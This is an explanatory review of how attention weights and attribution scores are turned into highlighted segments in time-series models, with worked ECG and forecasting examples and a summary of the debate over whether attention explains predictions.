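# Highlighted segments in time-series models: what attention weights and attribution scores show about what a model relies on

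## Time series, segments and the claims a highlight can make

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage on a patient's chest recorded hundreds of times a second, the hourly load on a power grid, or the daily price of a share. Machine-learning models classify time series, forecast how they will continue, and group similar ones. Many of these models are neural networks with far more internal numbers than a person could follow, so people often explain an output by highlighting, or colouring, a few stretches of the series that have high scores. Some scores are attention weights, which certain networks compute while producing their output. Others are attribution scores, which a separate procedure calculates afterwards to estimate the effect of each part of the input. What a reader can conclude from a highlight depends on how the score was calculated and what has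 been tested.

### Series, segments and tasks

*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, describes a time series as *m* time points with *d* real numbers at each. The series is univariate if *d* = 1 and multivariate if *d* is larger, in which case each of the *d* component series is called a variable, or channel. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, can be either. A single lead sampled 360 times a second gives 360 time points for a one-second heartbeat, with one voltage at each. The standard hospital recording has twelve leads, so it has twelve voltages at each time point.

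A segment, or sub-sequence, is a run of consecutive time points from position *p* to position *p* + *l* − 1, where the length *l* is at most *m*. Cardiologists divide a heartbeat this way. The P wave is a small bump that appears when the upper chambers (the atria) activate, the QRS complex is a sharp spike that appears when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and the T wave is a broader bump that appears as the ventricles recover.

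A classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. The heartbeat classifier in *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features* was trained on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of annotated ECGs, with labels such as normal beat, paced beat and premature ventricular contraction (a beat that starts too early, in the ventricles). A forecasting model outputs future values, so an explanation has to specify which future value it is about. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) describe a clinician who is checking a model that predicts blood pressure and cares more about a sudden drop than steady readings. A clustering algorithm groups similar series without predefined labels, and an explanation has to show why a series was placed in one group rather than a neighbouring one.

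### How networks process a series

A convolutional network slides a short row of weights, called a filter, along the series. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Sixty-four filters give sixty-four numbers at each position. Together these form a hidden vector, a list of numbers computed between input and output. The next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's hidden vectors. The receptive field of a hidden vector is the set of input time points that can affect it. For *L* layers with filters of width *k*, moved one step at a time, it spans 1 + *L*(*k* − 1) time points, so three layers of width 7 cover 19 points, about a twentieth of a second of the ECG above. Many networks also use pooling, which merges neighbouring positions into one and so widens the receptive field.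 *Implet* (Meng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) points out that pooling also makes a slightly stretched pattern equivalent to the original for the network.

A recurrent network processes the series one time point at a time. At time *t* it computes a hidden vector *h*ₜ from the new value *x*ₜ and the previous hidden vector *h*ₜ₋₁, so the receptive field of *h*ₜ includes every time point up to *t*. The common LSTM variant (long short-term memory) adds gates, which are computed factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content is kept at each step. A score attached to the hidden vector at time point 200 is therefore not a score for the input at that time point, since the vector may mostly hold information from time point 20.

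A transformer turns each time point, or each short patch of them, into a vector, adds information about its position, and then updates all positions in parallel. In each layer, every position receives a weighted average of vectors from across the series, and the weights are the attention weights. The receptive field of a single layer covers the whole series, unless the model blocks attention to later time points, as forecasting models often do.

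### Why segments

A cardiologist can learn almost nothing from a single voltage, and the same is true of most sensor data. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *State Graph based Explanation Approach for Black-box Time Series Model*, give the example of a head nod recorded by an acceleration sensor. The reading rises in the direction of gravity, returns to zero, rises in the opposite direction and returns to zero again, so the nod can't be identified from any one reading. *L2GTX* (2026) similarly argues for describing a rising trend over an interval or a pronounced peak, because people reason about series in those units. Meng and colleagues make a more practical complaint, that raw scores for single time points are "spiky", alternating between high and near-zero values in a way that is hard to take in.

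Theissler and colleagues describe a study by Hsu and colleagues, whose classifier used attention weights to mark parts of multivariate time series. Two medical doctors found its highlights on ECGs medically meaningless because the marks never covered an entire interval. On a second dataset, the doctors accepted about half of the explanations. Two doctors are a very small panel, but their objection concerned the unit of explanation, so better scores for individual time points would not have resolved it.

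Segments also have drawbacks. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *EXCODER* that a segment can be too coarse to show a short but critical variation. Someone also has to choose the segment length, and Theissler and colleagues warn that poorly chosen fixed-length intervals may cut through the relevant pattern.

The idea of explaining by segment is older than the current interest in explaining deep networks. It goes back at least to 2009, when Ye and Keogh, in *Time Series Shapelets*, proposed to classify a series by whether it contains something close to one short, discriminating segment, the shapelet. Their method takes a candidate segment and slides it along every series in the training data, recording the smallest distance it reaches in each. It then looks for the distance threshold that best separates the two classes. "Best" means the highest information gain,

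*I*(*D*) − *f*(*D*₁)*I*(*D*₁) − *f*(*D*₂)*I*(*D*₂),

where *D* is the dataset, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the parts on either side of the threshold, *f* is the fraction of series in each part, and *I* is the entropy, −*p*(A) log *p*(A) − *p*(B) log *p*(B), which is zero when a part contains only one class. The shapelet is the candidate with the highest gain. The search is expensive: a dataset of 200 series, each with 275 time points, yields 7,480,200 candidates, and Ye and Keogh put a brute-force search at about three days before they introduce ways of pruning it.

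Their worked example separates the leaves of stinging nettles from those of *Verbena urticifolia*, the "false nettle", after turning each leaf's outline into a univariate series. Comparing whole outlines did little better than guessing, because insect bites and differing stem lengths outweighed the subtle difference in shape. The shapelet is the stretch where the stem meets the leaf, at nearly a right angle in the nettle and a much shallower one in *Verbena*. The classifier labels a leaf *Verbena* if its outline comes within a distance of 5.1 of the shapelet, and nettle otherwise.

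In this classifier, the segment and its threshold are the decision rule, so the explanation necessarily matches the model. That match is no longer guaranteed when the shapelets come from a second model. For example, one could train a shapelet classifier to reproduce a neural network's outputs and present its segments as the network's reasons. Meng and colleagues object that these shapelets might describe the data rather than the network.

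In their review, Theissler and colleagues sort methods by the kind of explanation they return. Point-based methods give a score to every time point, and they include attention weights and most attribution scores. Segment-based methods return sub-sequences, such as shapelets. Instance-based methods return whole series, for example a typical member of the class, or a counterfactual, which is a series changed as little as possible so that the model assigns it a different class. Some methods fall between these types. LEFTIST, for example, cuts the series into equal segments and scores each one, and they class it as point-based but note that it lies somewhere in between. Many coloured segments in published figures are similarly mixed, because they begin as scores for time points that somebody then joins up.

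### Three readings of one coloured segment

Suppose a plot of a heartbeat shows one segment in red. A reader may think the model's output would change if that segment changed. This is a claim of faithfulness, the degree to which a highlight matches what the model's output depends on. The reader may also think the segment contains the real signal, the part of the trace that makes the beat abnormal. This is measured by localisation, the agreement between the highlight and the known position of a signal that researchers have either planted in artificial data or labelled in real data. The highlight may also simply look right to a cardiologist, which is called plausibility.

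In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility for models of language. They argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), distinguishes a faithful account of a model's decision from a correct argument for solving the task, which exists whatever the model does. This is similar to the distinction between faithfulness and localisation. In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) measure these two separately. They compute localisation only on synthetic data, where they know the right answer, and test faithfulness by adding or removing parts of the input in order of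 their scores.

An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A hospital's old ECG recorder leaves a faint click at the start of each trace, before the heartbeat. The ward that uses it treats most of the patients who have premature ventricular contractions, so the click is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, and a classifier learns to use it. Given a new trace of 360 time points, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.96 to premature ventricular contraction. Flattening the click lowers the probability to 0.08. Flattening the abnormally wide QRS complex, which any cardiologist would point to, lowers it only to 0.95.

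| Highlighted segment | Output after flattening it (0.96 before) | Covers the labelled signal | Sensible to a cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, time points 20–34 | 0.08 | No | No |
| Wide QRS complex, time points 150–199 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |

The highlight on the click is faithful but fails on the other two counts. The hospital needs this highlight because it reveals that the model will fail when someone replaces the recorder. The highlight on the QRS complex would reassure everyone, even though the model relies on the click. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with a convincing explanation. They suggest that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination for an explanation.

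Models do learn such shortcuts. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* summarises work by DeGrave and colleagues showing that detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays can rely on text markers and border artefacts. According to *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, a model trained on ECGs may likewise learn the heart rate if most training examples of an arrhythmia share the same rate.

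Plausibility and localisation agree in the invented case, but they can differ. A few scattered marks inside the QRS complex would all fall on the labelled signal, yet a doctor could still find them meaningless, as happened with the marks in Hsu and colleagues' study. Researchers also now use networks to detect conditions that doctors do not traditionally diagnose by ECG, and *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* gives a raised potassium level as one example. For such conditions, cardiologists may have little expectation of where the highlight should fall, so their judgement is a weaker guide.

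Published work often treats one of these properties as evidence of another. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* reports a network that sorts fast atrial rhythms by their mechanism. Its highlights fell on the atrial activity rather than the QRS complex, and the study takes this to show that the network uses the expected parts of the ECG. That inference also requires the highlighting method to track what the network responds to, which the position of the highlights cannot establish. In *Discriminating electrocardiographic responses to His-bundle pacing using machine learning*, a study of responses to one form of pacemaker stimulation, the highlights resembled what humans assess when the network was right but often looked nonspecific when it was wrong. The network may have found nothing definite in the traces it got wrong, or the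 highlighting method may have failed on them, and the highlights alone cannot show which.

Papers can use localisation as a substitute for faithfulness in the same way. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which proposes a classifier meant to be interpretable, measures "faithfulness" on artificial series of 128 time points by comparing highlights with masks that mark where the researchers planted short class-defining patterns. A good score is some evidence about what the model relies on, since a model that classifies well has probably found the patterns. But two of the datasets also contain a weak class-dependent offset along one channel, which the masks omit. If a model classified by the offset, a highlight that correctly showed this would count as an error. *CoLaX* (2026) compares highlights with known positions where a dataset supplies them and removes the highlighted parts where it does not, so its results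 measure different things on different datasets.

### What "relies on" means

In this report, a model's reliance on a segment means how its output responds to a specified change. If *f* is the chosen output, such as the probability of one class, and *x*′ is a copy of the series *x* with the segment replaced, the response is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Flattening the click gives a response of 0.88, and flattening the QRS complex gives 0.01. A different replacement could give different numbers, so a statement about reliance is incomplete unless it specifies the output and the change. Reliance is also a matter of degree, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness instead of declaring methods faithful or unfaithful. The change can also be made inside the model, by overwriting an attention weight or a hidden vector.

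None of this shows the steps by which the model computes its answer. One classifier might measure the width of the QRS complex and another the area under it. Flattening the complex might lower both outputs by the same amount, and the two highlights would then be identical even though the computations differ. Jacovi and Goldberg find no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process". They observe that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but they do not defend this assumption. Reliance in the sense above does not require it. To tell the two classifiers apart, one would have to try changes that affect width and area differently, or look at the hidden vectors, because a highlight over the QRS complex contains neither kind of information.

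## How attention weights become a highlighted segment

A transformer computes a matrix of attention weights in every head of every layer, but a plot usually has room for only one number per time point. Turning the weights into a highlight therefore takes several decisions. Because the network computes these weights while producing its output, they can suggest what the output depends on, but the size of a weight only partly determines a segment's effect on the output.

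### From time points to weights

A transformer converts the series into vectors called tokens. In the simplest design, each time point becomes one token. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, built a forecasting model of this kind to imitate a slow simulation code for severe accidents in nuclear power plants. Each token combines ten physical readings, such as the water level in the reactor vessel, with ten on/off values, such as whether a pump is running. A high weight on a token therefore points to a time but doesn't show which of the twenty numbers mattered.

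Other models cut the series into patches and make one token from each. This saves computation but makes the highlight coarser. Suppose a model cuts the 360 time points of the heartbeat with the recorder click into eighteen patches of 20. The click runs from time point 20 to 34, so it falls partly in the first patch and partly in the second. Highlighting both patches marks 40 time points, though the click lasts only 15. The weights can't show where inside a patch the click begins.

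Within a layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are the vectors that the weights average. The score between positions *i* and *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₖ,

where the dot product multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results, and *d*ₖ is their length. Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax then turns the scores in row *i* into weights,

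*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ),

which are positive and sum to one. The new vector at position *i* is the weighted sum *h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. In matrix form the whole operation is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*ₖ)*V*. The matrix of weights has one row for each query position and one column for each position that supplies a value.

If two segments, each a single token, have scores of 1.39 and 0, the exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Scores of −8.61 and −10 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the difference between scores. A weight of 0.8 therefore shows only that a segment matched the query better than the other one did, not that it matched well. The weights also sum to one when nothing in the series is relevant to the output, so noise has to receive them. Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2022) warn in *Rethinking Attention Mechanism in Time Series Classification*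 that attention can treat irrelevant tokens as related and give them larger weights.

Most layers run several heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The model joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix. It then adds the layer's input back in (a residual connection) and passes each position's vector through a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, a final step turns the vectors into class probabilities or a forecast.

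The number of attention weights grows quickly with the number of layers and heads and the length of the series. Jeong and colleagues' model has eight layers of four heads, which gives 32 attention matrices for an input of only ten time points. *TimeMIL* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) classifies multivariate series with two transformer layers of eight heads each. For a series of 640 time points plus one extra token, the highlight has 640 numbers, but the two layers have about 6.6 million weights, which the model approximates to save time.

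### A large weight with a small effect

The values in the weighted sum can differ greatly in how much they affect the output. Suppose the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, and the class score is a linear function of the weighted sum. One unit of weight on the first segment adds 0.1 to the score, and one unit on the second adds 2.0. The first segment then contributes 0.08 and the second 0.40. The second contributes five times as much, but an attention highlight would mark the first.

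| Case | Segment | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Both positive | Second | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| First negative | First | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.24 |
| First negative | Second | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

In the negative case, the first segment lowers the class score. It still gets the strongest colour because softmax weights cannot be negative. A reader would probably take the segment as the main evidence for the class.

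Even these contributions don't determine how the output would respond to a change. In the first case the score is 0.48, leaving aside any constant. Removing the first segment, which has the most attention, can lower or raise this score depending on how it is removed. Deleting its term from the sum lowers the score by 0.08. Blocking the segment before the softmax raises the second segment's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 and the score to 2.0.

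The last step of Jeong and colleagues' model has the same linear form as this example. A learned query gives each of the ten time points in the window a pooling weight, and a single linear layer turns the weighted sum of their vectors into the forecast. Each time point's contribution is its pooling weight times a number that depends on its vector, and some classifiers output such products directly. The linear layer forecasts ten variables from the same sum, so all ten share one curve of pooling weights, even if a time point raises the forecast water level and lowers the forecast pressure.

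*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) describes a model designed to keep some information out of its attention weights. The model detects when someone wearing sensor glasses switches tasks. Its tokens are events, such as a blink or the start of a head movement, each with an onset time and a duration. The event type and onset time enter the queries and keys, but the duration enters only the values. Lengthening a blink while holding every onset fixed would therefore change the blink's contribution but none of the attention weights. Adding durations raised the detector's average AUC (a measure of how well its scores separate the two classes) to 0.909, so the model evidently makes some use of them, but a plot of its attention weights would not show them.

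### What a position holds when attention reaches it

The plot shows each weight at a single time point, but the model assigns weights to hidden vectors. In Chen and colleagues' classifier, a convolutional network processes the series before attention, so each hidden vector has a receptive field of many time points (19 in the earlier example). The model then adds position information by convolving the hidden vectors with wave-shaped filters, which mixes neighbouring times again. A sharp peak in the attention curve at time point 100 may therefore be due to something nine time points away.

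The attention layers mix information across longer distances in time, so a weight in the second layer may apply to a vector that retains little from its own time point. In *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) point out that analysts often interpret such weights as if they applied to the original input. Zhao and colleagues' model compresses the series into learned mixtures of positions before it applies attention, so a weight on a mixture doesn't correspond to a single time point.

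Information can also reach the output without passing through the attention weights. Ouyang and colleagues explain that setting all the weights in a standard layer to zero does not give a neutral output, because the residual connection still carries the input vectors forward. Zeroing a single head also leaves the other heads active. The researchers wanted zero attention to mean the same thing for every input, so they used one head and removed the residual connection around it. A standard transformer has multiple heads and keeps its residual connections. Its later layers also transform the weighted sum, which loosens the link between the size of a weight and the final prediction.

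### Reducing many matrices to one curve

Chen and colleagues add a class token, an extra learned vector, to the tokens of the series and pass only its final vector to the classifier. They base the highlight on the class token's row of the attention matrix, which has one weight per time point. This choice is well motivated for the last layer because, under exact attention, the other rows of that layer only update vectors that the classifier never receives. Their formula still gives a separate map for each head, and they write that a pooling-based approximation can supply the importance score.

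They tested the maps on artificial series of 120 time points, in which one class contains a noisy pulse about 20 time points long and the other contains only noise. They report that the example map locates the pulse accurately, and that maps for series from two real datasets are also accurate. The artificial case is evidence that the maps can locate a distinguishing segment, but it is an easy test because the pulse is much larger than the noise and is the only difference between the classes.

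In a forecasting model, a common alternative is to use the last time point's row of attention weights. Jeong and colleagues average this row over the four heads of the final layer only. They caution that it cannot describe the full prediction, because their model pools the vectors of all ten time points and the row shows only how the model forms the last of these vectors.

An analyst with no preferred query can average the attention weights over all *n* queries. The resulting column mean, *c*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ, weights every query equally, regardless of how much it affects the output. In a classifier with 120 time points and a class token, the class token's row has a weight of 1/121 in the average.

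The column mean can also produce a highlight through masking alone. Suppose a forecasting model with ten time points blocks attention to later ones by setting those scores to minus infinity, and every query spreads its weight evenly over the positions it can attend to. The first row gives 1.0 to time point 1, the second gives 0.5 to each of the first two, and the tenth gives 0.1 to all of them. The column mean is then 0.29 for time point 1 and 0.01 for time point 10, so the plot shows a strong highlight at the start of the window.

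Each row of an attention matrix sums to one, so averaging along the rows gives the same value at every time step. Schwenke and Atzmueller combine the matrices of all heads and layers by taking the maximum or the sum at each entry, then reduce the combined matrix to a curve in the same way. One of their formulas, as printed, sums each row. If the earlier steps also used sums, every row total equals the number of heads times the number of layers, and the curve is flat for any series. The indices in the formula may be swapped, since summing the columns would give a usable curve.

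Combining heads raises a similar problem. If one head gives two segments the weights 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 for both, which hides that each head weighted one segment much more than the other. The maximum is 0.9 for both, which shows that each segment received a high weight from one of the heads, but not which head had more effect on the output.

Attention rollout is a way of combining layers that takes account of the mixing between them. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the resulting matrix half and half with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

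*R* = (½*A*ᴸ + ½*I*) ⋯ (½*A*² + ½*I*)(½*A*¹ + ½*I*).

One then reads a row of *R* as before. For example, a two-layer model might receive two segments, A and B, with its output read from B's position. In the first layer, B's row has a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, while A's row has all its weight on A. In the second layer, B's row has a weight of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B.

| Reading | Segment A | Segment B |
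|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product of the layers, ignoring residual connections | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The last layer's attention weights alone would highlight B, but most of what that layer takes from B's position came from A. Rollout gives A and B nearly equal scores because it assumes that half of each vector passes through every layer unchanged. That fraction is a convention, and the true share varies between models and inputs. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so its scores have the same weakness as the 0.8 in the earlier example.

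### Averaging over overlapping windows

When a forecasting model moves along a series one time point at a time, each time point appears in several input windows, so its weights also have to be combined across windows. Jeong and colleagues' model uses a window length of *k* = 10, so a time point appears in ten consecutive windows, moving from the newest position to the oldest. For one simulated accident, Jeong and colleagues plotted the largest and the mean last-row weight that each time point received across these windows. The largest weight was 0.25 to 0.34 in the quiet later phase and reached 0.8 during a burst of change 20 hours in, while the mean stayed at 0.1 throughout.

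The flat mean follows from the softmax. Let *w*₁ to *w*₁₀ be the weights on the ten places in a window, from oldest to newest. If these weights stay roughly the same from one window to the next, a time point collects *w*₁₀ first, then *w*₉, and so on down to *w*₁. Its mean is

(*w*₁₀ + *w*₉ + ⋯ + *w*₁) / 10 = 1/10,

because the weights in a window sum to one. The result is the same whether the model spreads its attention evenly or puts 0.8 on the newest time point. The maximum would be 0.1 in one case and 0.8 in the other. Even a sudden change hardly registers in the mean. If the newest time point receives 0.8 in a single window and every other window is even, its mean rises only to 0.17.

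The mean would differ from 1/*k* if the model's attention followed a particular event. For example, if the moment a pump failed kept a weight of 0.5 in all ten windows, its mean would be 0.5. The flat line therefore fits a model whose weights depend mostly on how recent a time point is. Jeong and colleagues' other figures support this interpretation. The newest time point had the largest weight in 94.3% of windows in the same accident, and in more than 90% of windows in each of 42 sampled accidents.

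A reader could conclude from the mean alone that the burst made no difference to the attention, or from the maximum alone that the model kept drawing on the burst for hours afterwards. The model could not have done that, because a window reaches back only 2.25 hours. The maximum also makes much of the series look important. The newest time point in a window has a median weight of 0.29, so at least half the time points have a maximum weight nearly three times the even level or higher.

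Jeong and colleagues use the maximum for the pooling weights too, because an average would smooth out short peaks. The resulting curve tends to be higher where the plant's readings change quickly. The rank correlation between the two is positive in 38 of the 42 accidents, but the median is only 0.27, and they present the attention results as descriptive evidence.

### Cutting the curve into segments

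An analyst usually turns a curve into a highlighted segment by colouring the time points above a threshold and joining up neighbours. Schwenke and Atzmueller use two thresholds. They keep the time points above the higher one, reduce each run of time points between the two thresholds to a single point at its centre, and drop the rest. They set the thresholds relative to either the mean or the maximum of the curve, and say that a person has to tune them for each problem.

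A threshold set as a fraction of the maximum always leaves something highlighted, however even the weights are. A colour scale stretched over the range of the weights has the same effect. With 120 time points, perfectly even attention gives each a weight of 0.0083. If the actual weights range from 0.0080 to 0.0086, such a scale still produces dark and bright segments, just as it would for sharply peaked weights. A scale that starts at zero, with the even weight of 0.0083 marked on it, would prevent this.

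The length of an event also affects how important it looks. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a rapid eye movement lasts 0.672 seconds and the speeding-up phase of a head movement lasts 0.12 seconds, or about 40 and 7 time points at their sampling rate of 60 per second. Suppose a model with one token per time point gives the eye movement a total weight of 0.4 and the head movement 0.2. A plot of single time points makes the head movement look almost three times as important, because its weight per time point is 0.029, compared with 0.010 for the eye movement. Adding up the weights within each segment instead makes the eye movement look twice as important. Ouyang and colleagues use one token per event partly to avoid diluting the weight of long events in this way.

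Schwenke and Atzmueller also summarise attention for a whole class. They first replace the values in each series with a few symbols, such as low, middle and high. For each class, they collect the weights between every pair of symbols at every pair of positions across the training series. They then reduce these to one curve per symbol by taking the maximum, median or mean over the query positions. For a class of slowly falling series, the summary shows high values near the start and low values near the end, as it should.

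A summary of attention weights across training series mixes how strongly the model weights a symbol with how often the symbol occurs. Schwenke and Atzmueller offer two versions, one that sums the weights and one that averages them over the symbol's occurrences. Suppose "low" appears at some position in 50 training series with a weight of 0.05 each time, and "high" appears there in one series with a weight of 0.6. The sum is 2.5 for "low" and 0.6 for "high", so the first version highlights "low". The second highlights "high", because its average is 0.6 compared with 0.05 for "low", even though that average comes from a single series. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that sums can hide rare but strongly weighted positions and that averages can exaggerate an outlier, and they found that the better choice depends on the dataset.

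## What tests of attention weights have found

The arithmetic above shows that a segment can have a large attention weight and a small effect on the output. Researchers first tested how often this happens in trained language models, where the positions are words instead of time points. Researchers who study time series still use arguments and methods from the dispute that followed.

### The dispute over language models

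The dispute began with two experiments by Jain and Wallace in 2019, which Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) describe in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. The models pass a text through a recurrent network and combine the hidden vectors in one attention layer. In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the word's vector changes slightly, and the change in output when the word is left out. These two measures agreed well with each other but not with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this result. It bears directly on faithfulness, because leaving a word out and recording the change in output measures how much the model relies on that word.

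In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights for a given text. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. They found such weights for many texts, and argued that if very different weights give the same output, the original weights cannot be a faithful explanation of it.

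Part of this result follows from the number of weights. Suppose the class score is *s* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the weight on position *i* and *e*ᵢ is the effect per unit of weight. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, so a review of average length has 179 weights. These weights only have to sum to one and give the same *s*, which leaves 177 independent directions in which they can vary without changing the score. A heartbeat with one token for each of its 360 time points would leave 358. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point less formally and conclude that the search's success is no surprise.

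They also object that no model produced the alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, using parameters that it learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace ran a separate search for every text and left those parameters out of it. To meet this objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's outputs while attending elsewhere. For each text it minimised

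TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*_b) − *λ* KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*_b),

where the first term is the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and *λ* sets how much the second counts. On the film reviews, the predicted probabilities of the two models differed by 0.014 on average. Their attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.693, and the second model classified as well as the first. So coherent alternatives exist, although they had to stay closer to the original weights than the sets that Jain and Wallace found text by text.

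Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. This seems right for two separately trained models, since they may rely on different words and each highlight may be correct for its own model. The argument is weaker when the weights are changed within a single model. If the output stays the same when most of the weight is moved to other words, the output did not depend on where that weight was.

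Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention at all, by fixing all attention weights to be equal and retraining. The F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for predicting diabetes from hospital notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. Because the news model did almost as well without learned attention weights, there is little point in debating whether its highlights explain its predictions. Anyone who wants to publish attention highlights for a time-series classifier can run the same check.

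In a further test, they gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On the diabetes notes, this network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.503 with the imitating model's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore pick out words that are informative about the diagnosis, but the test does not show whether that model relied on those words at those positions.

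### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the attention layer more directly. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others so that they summed to one again, and measured the change in output. With the linear score above, erasing position *i* in this way gives a new score *s*′, and the drop is

*s* − *s*′ = [*a*ᵢ / (1 − *a*ᵢ)] (*e*ᵢ − *s*).

For the first segment in the earlier example, this gives a drop of 4 × (0.1 − 0.48) = −1.52, which means the score rises by 1.52. Blocking the segment before the softmax raises the score by the same amount. If *a*ᵢ is tiny, the drop is tiny unless the position's effect is extreme. But even when *a*ᵢ is large, the drop can be close to zero if the position's effect per unit of weight is close to the average over the whole input.

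Serrano and Smith trained classifiers with five or ten classes on four datasets of reviews and questions. Erasing the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. This is evidence in favour of attention, but in 84% to 90% of the documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class, even though these models usually attended over ten sentences or fewer.

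They then removed positions one at a time until the predicted class changed, and compared several orders of removal. One order followed the attention weights, and another followed the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, which is *e*ᵢ in the linear example. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than a random order. A reader who looked only at the strongest weights would often have missed a smaller set of positions whose removal was enough to change the prediction.

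The result depended heavily on the part of the network before the attention layer. When that part was a recurrent network, the decision did not change until most of the weights were erased. The decision changed much sooner with a convolutional network, which mixed each word only with its near neighbours. It changed soonest in models that did no mixing, and in those the attention order did as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that the recurrent network spreads the evidence over many hidden vectors. If so, every *e*ᵢ in the formula lies close to *s*, and erasing any one position changes little. Their models had a single set of weights in the last attention layer, and they caution that the self-attention in transformers could behave differently.

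### Different seeds, different highlights

To find out how much attention weights vary when no one is deliberately trying to change them, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of their model that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. The weights hardly changed on sentences from film reviews but changed a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for the same patients less remarkable.

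Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, report a larger effect. They trained ten copies of each of several text classifiers and compared the words marked as most important in each copy. On average, 40% to 60% of these words differed between copies, although the standard deviation of accuracy for their convolutional models was only about 1.5 percentage points. Highlights from gradients and from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input, changed in a similar way, so the instability isn't limited to attention. The copies may really rely on different words. Either way, it would be a mistake to present a highlight from one training run as a property of the task.

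### Attention and the hour of peak demand

*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) tests attention weights in a model that forecasts the next 24 hours of Panama's electricity demand from the previous 168. The model turns the past week into an image and summarises it as a single vector, which is the query for 24 tokens, one for each hour of the coming day. Each token holds twelve weather values (four measurements at three places) and three calendar values, but no demand. Averaging the attention weights over the heads gives one number per future hour.

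A high attention weight at 3 p.m. does not necessarily mean that the model predicts an event at 3 p.m. Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether the hour with the highest weight is the hour of peak demand, using the 31 days of January 2019, which were not in the training data. The hour with the highest weight never matched the observed peak, and its median error was 5 hours. The model's forecast placed the peak at the right hour on 51.6% of the days, with a median error of 0 hours. The forecast was closer to the observed peak on 27 days, the highest-weighted hour was closer on 2, and they tied on 2.

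Small fluctuations can shift the maximum of a nearly flat curve, so the researchers also added up the attention within one hour of each peak. Even attention would put 12.5% of the weight on such a three-hour window. The actual share was 1.16 times that level around the observed peak, 1.11 times around the forecast peak, and 1.14 times around the peak of the same day a week earlier. Attention therefore did not favour the peak that the model had forecast.

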